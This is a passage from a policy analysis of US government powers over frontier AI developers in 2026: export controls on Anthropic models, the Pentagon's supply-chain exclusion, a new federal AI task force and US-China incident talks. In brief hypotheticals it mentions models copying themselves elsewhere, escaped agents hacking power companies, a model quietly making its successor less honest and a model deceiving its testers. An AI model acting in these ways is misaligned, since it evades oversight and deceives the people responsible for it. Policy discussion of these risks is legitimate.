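The officials' decision is easier to defend given what they knew on June 12. Anthropic had said in April that an earlier Mythos model was too risky to release widely. A trusted company then reported a way around the safeguards on that model's successor, and waiting another week might have allowed a serious attack. Anyone who wants governments to act on early warnings has to accept some false alarms, but these do harm if they persuade other countries that American models are unreliable. The Cairo Review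 expects the case to make freely downloadable Chinese models, which Washington can't switch off, more attractive abroad.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license, effective immediately. Officials had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited its power to put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power over goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

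Neither power clearly covers what the department did. An export normally involves giving someone abroad a product or the technology behind it. US law also counts showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users never receive the model. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. The department had said for years that using software remotely in this way wasn't an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls.

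The department could reply that answers can give away a model's abilities, because a foreign developer can train its own model on the answers to millions of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreign national in the United States as sharing its source code, even though engineers can work backward from one to the other with enough effort. The order also covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, although the second power concerns military intelligence in particular countries.

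No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore try this again, and a company would once more have to decide within hours whether to obey.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

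Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use.

In late February 2026, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it didn't give in. He also threatened to use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without those limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated his company as a danger to national security and the other its models as essential to it.

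Hegseth carried out the first threat on March 3, when he formally excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems, and contractors could no longer use them for Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the results differed:

- On August 27, a district judge in California ruled for Anthropic. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that openly enforcing the terms of a contract was neither. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.
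- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The law in that case also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the appeals court's reading of the law could apply to any supplier able to update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. That reading could also apply to safety training. Suppose a company trained its model to refuse to help build a successor until people had checked its work. If the Pentagon wanted the successor quickly, it could call that refusal a supply chain risk. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive acts. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

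Anthropic kept its limits on military use after the exclusion, and investors valued the company at $965 billion a few months later. The government can make a safety policy expensive by refusing to buy from a company, but a company with enough other customers can afford to keep the policy.

### What each law could stop

None of the laws in these disputes was written to stop a company from training a model:

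| Power | What it allows | Could it stop a release? | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can require a license before foreigners receive controlled technology | Yes in practice, but no court has approved this use | Only indirectly, by keeping foreign staff away from the model |
| Defense Production Act | The president can put government orders first, direct scarce supplies and demand information | Not directly | Perhaps, by taking the chips a run needs |
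| Emergency economic powers | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Perhaps for foreign users | Only indirectly, for example by blocking foreign investment |
| Supply chain exclusion | An agency can remove a product from its own systems and its contractors' work | Only for government customers | No |

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. That was a modest use of the law, though such reports would help officials learn about internal models. Hegseth's threat went much further, and lawyers can dispute whether the Act lets the government demand a version of a product that the company has never sold. Neither use would have stopped a company from training a model.

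The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives presidents emergency economic powers, which they mostly use for sanctions. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a company could argue that a model's answers qualify. The law would give a president even less power over an American company training a model in the United States with American money.

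Export controls could slow a training run by barring foreign nationals from working with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers were foreign nationals, the company might have to halt the run while it reassigned their work. Rozenshtein warns that a rule like this could exclude the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The rule would also become less effective as AI took over the research, since the company would need fewer researchers of any nationality.

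The June order had a similar gap. Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use the two models without a license, but its American employees could have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor throughout the ban. Someone worried about automated AI R&D would have wanted almost the opposite, an order that let customers keep a well-guarded product but limited the company's internal use of the model.

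### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, five days after the White House Accord, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic, and Kupor came from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's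 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Trump told it to coordinate federal policy so that the US "continues to lead the World" in AI, and to protect Americans' interests. It is supposed to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the report is due around February 1, 2027. It will also review how the government learns about AI incidents, including hacks, and recommend improvements that use existing legal powers, according to Financial Express.

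Putting the head of US intelligence in charge of the force makes AI look more like a security matter, but it doesn't give the force the power to stop a developer, because its role is to coordinate and advise. In an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help the US deal with AI's other risks. That makes sense for hostile hackers but less sense for misalignment, since the country in front would be the first to run a model that nobody knew how to control.

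### Talking to China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of what Mythos could do. On September 25, after the two leaders met again, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China–U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

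Before the September announcement, the Cairo Review predicted that the US and China were more likely to agree on a way to manage crises than on limits to AI. It suggested they might agree to warn each other about incidents and about groups such as terrorists while the race continued. It also expected each side to keep repeating its main fear, which for American officials is that safety talks will hand technology to China, and for Chinese officials is that the talks will become an excuse for holding China back.

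An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose a Chinese developer's agents escaped and broke into American power companies. Without a warning, the US government might think the Chinese military had attacked. If the Chinese government could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and share what it knew, both governments could concentrate on stopping the agents.

### What officials have been trying to prevent

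So far, security officials have mainly worried about who can use AI and what for. In the Pentagon's dispute, they wanted fewer limits on a model. In June, they wanted to stop hackers and foreigners from getting dangerous help, and they first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because they trusted the organizations that would use it. When Lutnick approved Fable 5, he said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

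Some of what US security bodies do could also help with misalignment. Better security makes it harder for a spy to steal a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Government testers with early access to models could look for deception as well as hacking ability. The Hugging Face attack also gave officials who think only about cybersecurity a reason to care about misaligned agents, since these agents can hack systems.

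That is probably the most realistic way for security bodies to become interested in misalignment, but it would draw their attention mainly to the kinds that resemble a cyberattack. An official can see why an agent that breaks into another company is dangerous, but might see no security problem in a model that quietly makes its successor less honest. Officials who define the problem as hacking could also decide they had solved it once a model's safeguards blocked hackers.

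### How likely further control is

More intervention in releases is very likely, since it worked in June and companies now expect it. A formal order to stop a training run looks unlikely before the current president leaves office in January 2029, unless there is a shock much worse than the Hugging Face attack. The main obstacle is that he doesn't want a slowdown. Weak legal powers might be less of an obstacle, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said the industry should slow down, so they might welcome a request that applied to everyone.

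Full government ownership is even less likely, because buying all of Anthropic at its 2026 valuation would cost nearly a trillion dollars. A minority stake is more plausible. Trump has shown interest in stakes in leading AI companies, and the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Five percent of Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion, but it wouldn't by itself give officials a say in how the company trains its models.

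The Cairo Review names four things that could bring much tighter control:

1. A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or automated research.
2. Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability.
3. The military comes to depend on frontier models.
4. China makes a breakthrough, or officials find that it has combined frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the US lead.

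A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this as contingency planning, and a single phrase in a draft is weak evidence that Congress would fund a takeover.

The Cairo Review gives no probabilities for any of this. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, but that estimate covers control over training only through an international deal. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project by 2027 or 2028 is hard to score, because "some form" of project could mean anything from a shared data center to a full merger.

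### Questions worth forecasting

Forecasters could get clearer answers by asking about control and ownership separately, in words that leave little room for argument:

- Before January 20, 2029, will a US federal agency order a frontier developer to stop, delay or shrink a training run?
- Before that date, will a US federal agency order a frontier developer to stop using a model internally?
- Before that date, will the US government hold more than half of the voting shares in a frontier developer, or gain the right to appoint most of its directors?

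A private request like the one OpenAI received wouldn't count, so forecasters would need another question to cover those. It would also be more useful if they answered twice, once for the world as it is and once assuming an AI incident that kills at least 100 people. A large gap between the two answers would mean that government control depends mostly on a disaster happening early enough.

Clayton's report should provide some evidence sooner. If it recommends that companies tell the government about models they use only internally, and that some agency be able to suspend that use, security officials will have started to address the part of the problem the June order missed. If it deals only with hackers, foreign access and staying ahead of China, more government control probably won't mean more control over misalignment.

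The best test would be a case in which officials had to choose between safety and the US lead over China. Suppose CAISI found that the most capable American model was deceiving its testers, and intelligence agencies reported that China was two months behind. If officials ordered the company to stop using the model for research, that would be strong evidence that security bodies can treat misalignment as a threat in its own right. If they instead classified the finding and told the company to keep going, their intervention would have made the outcome more dangerous.
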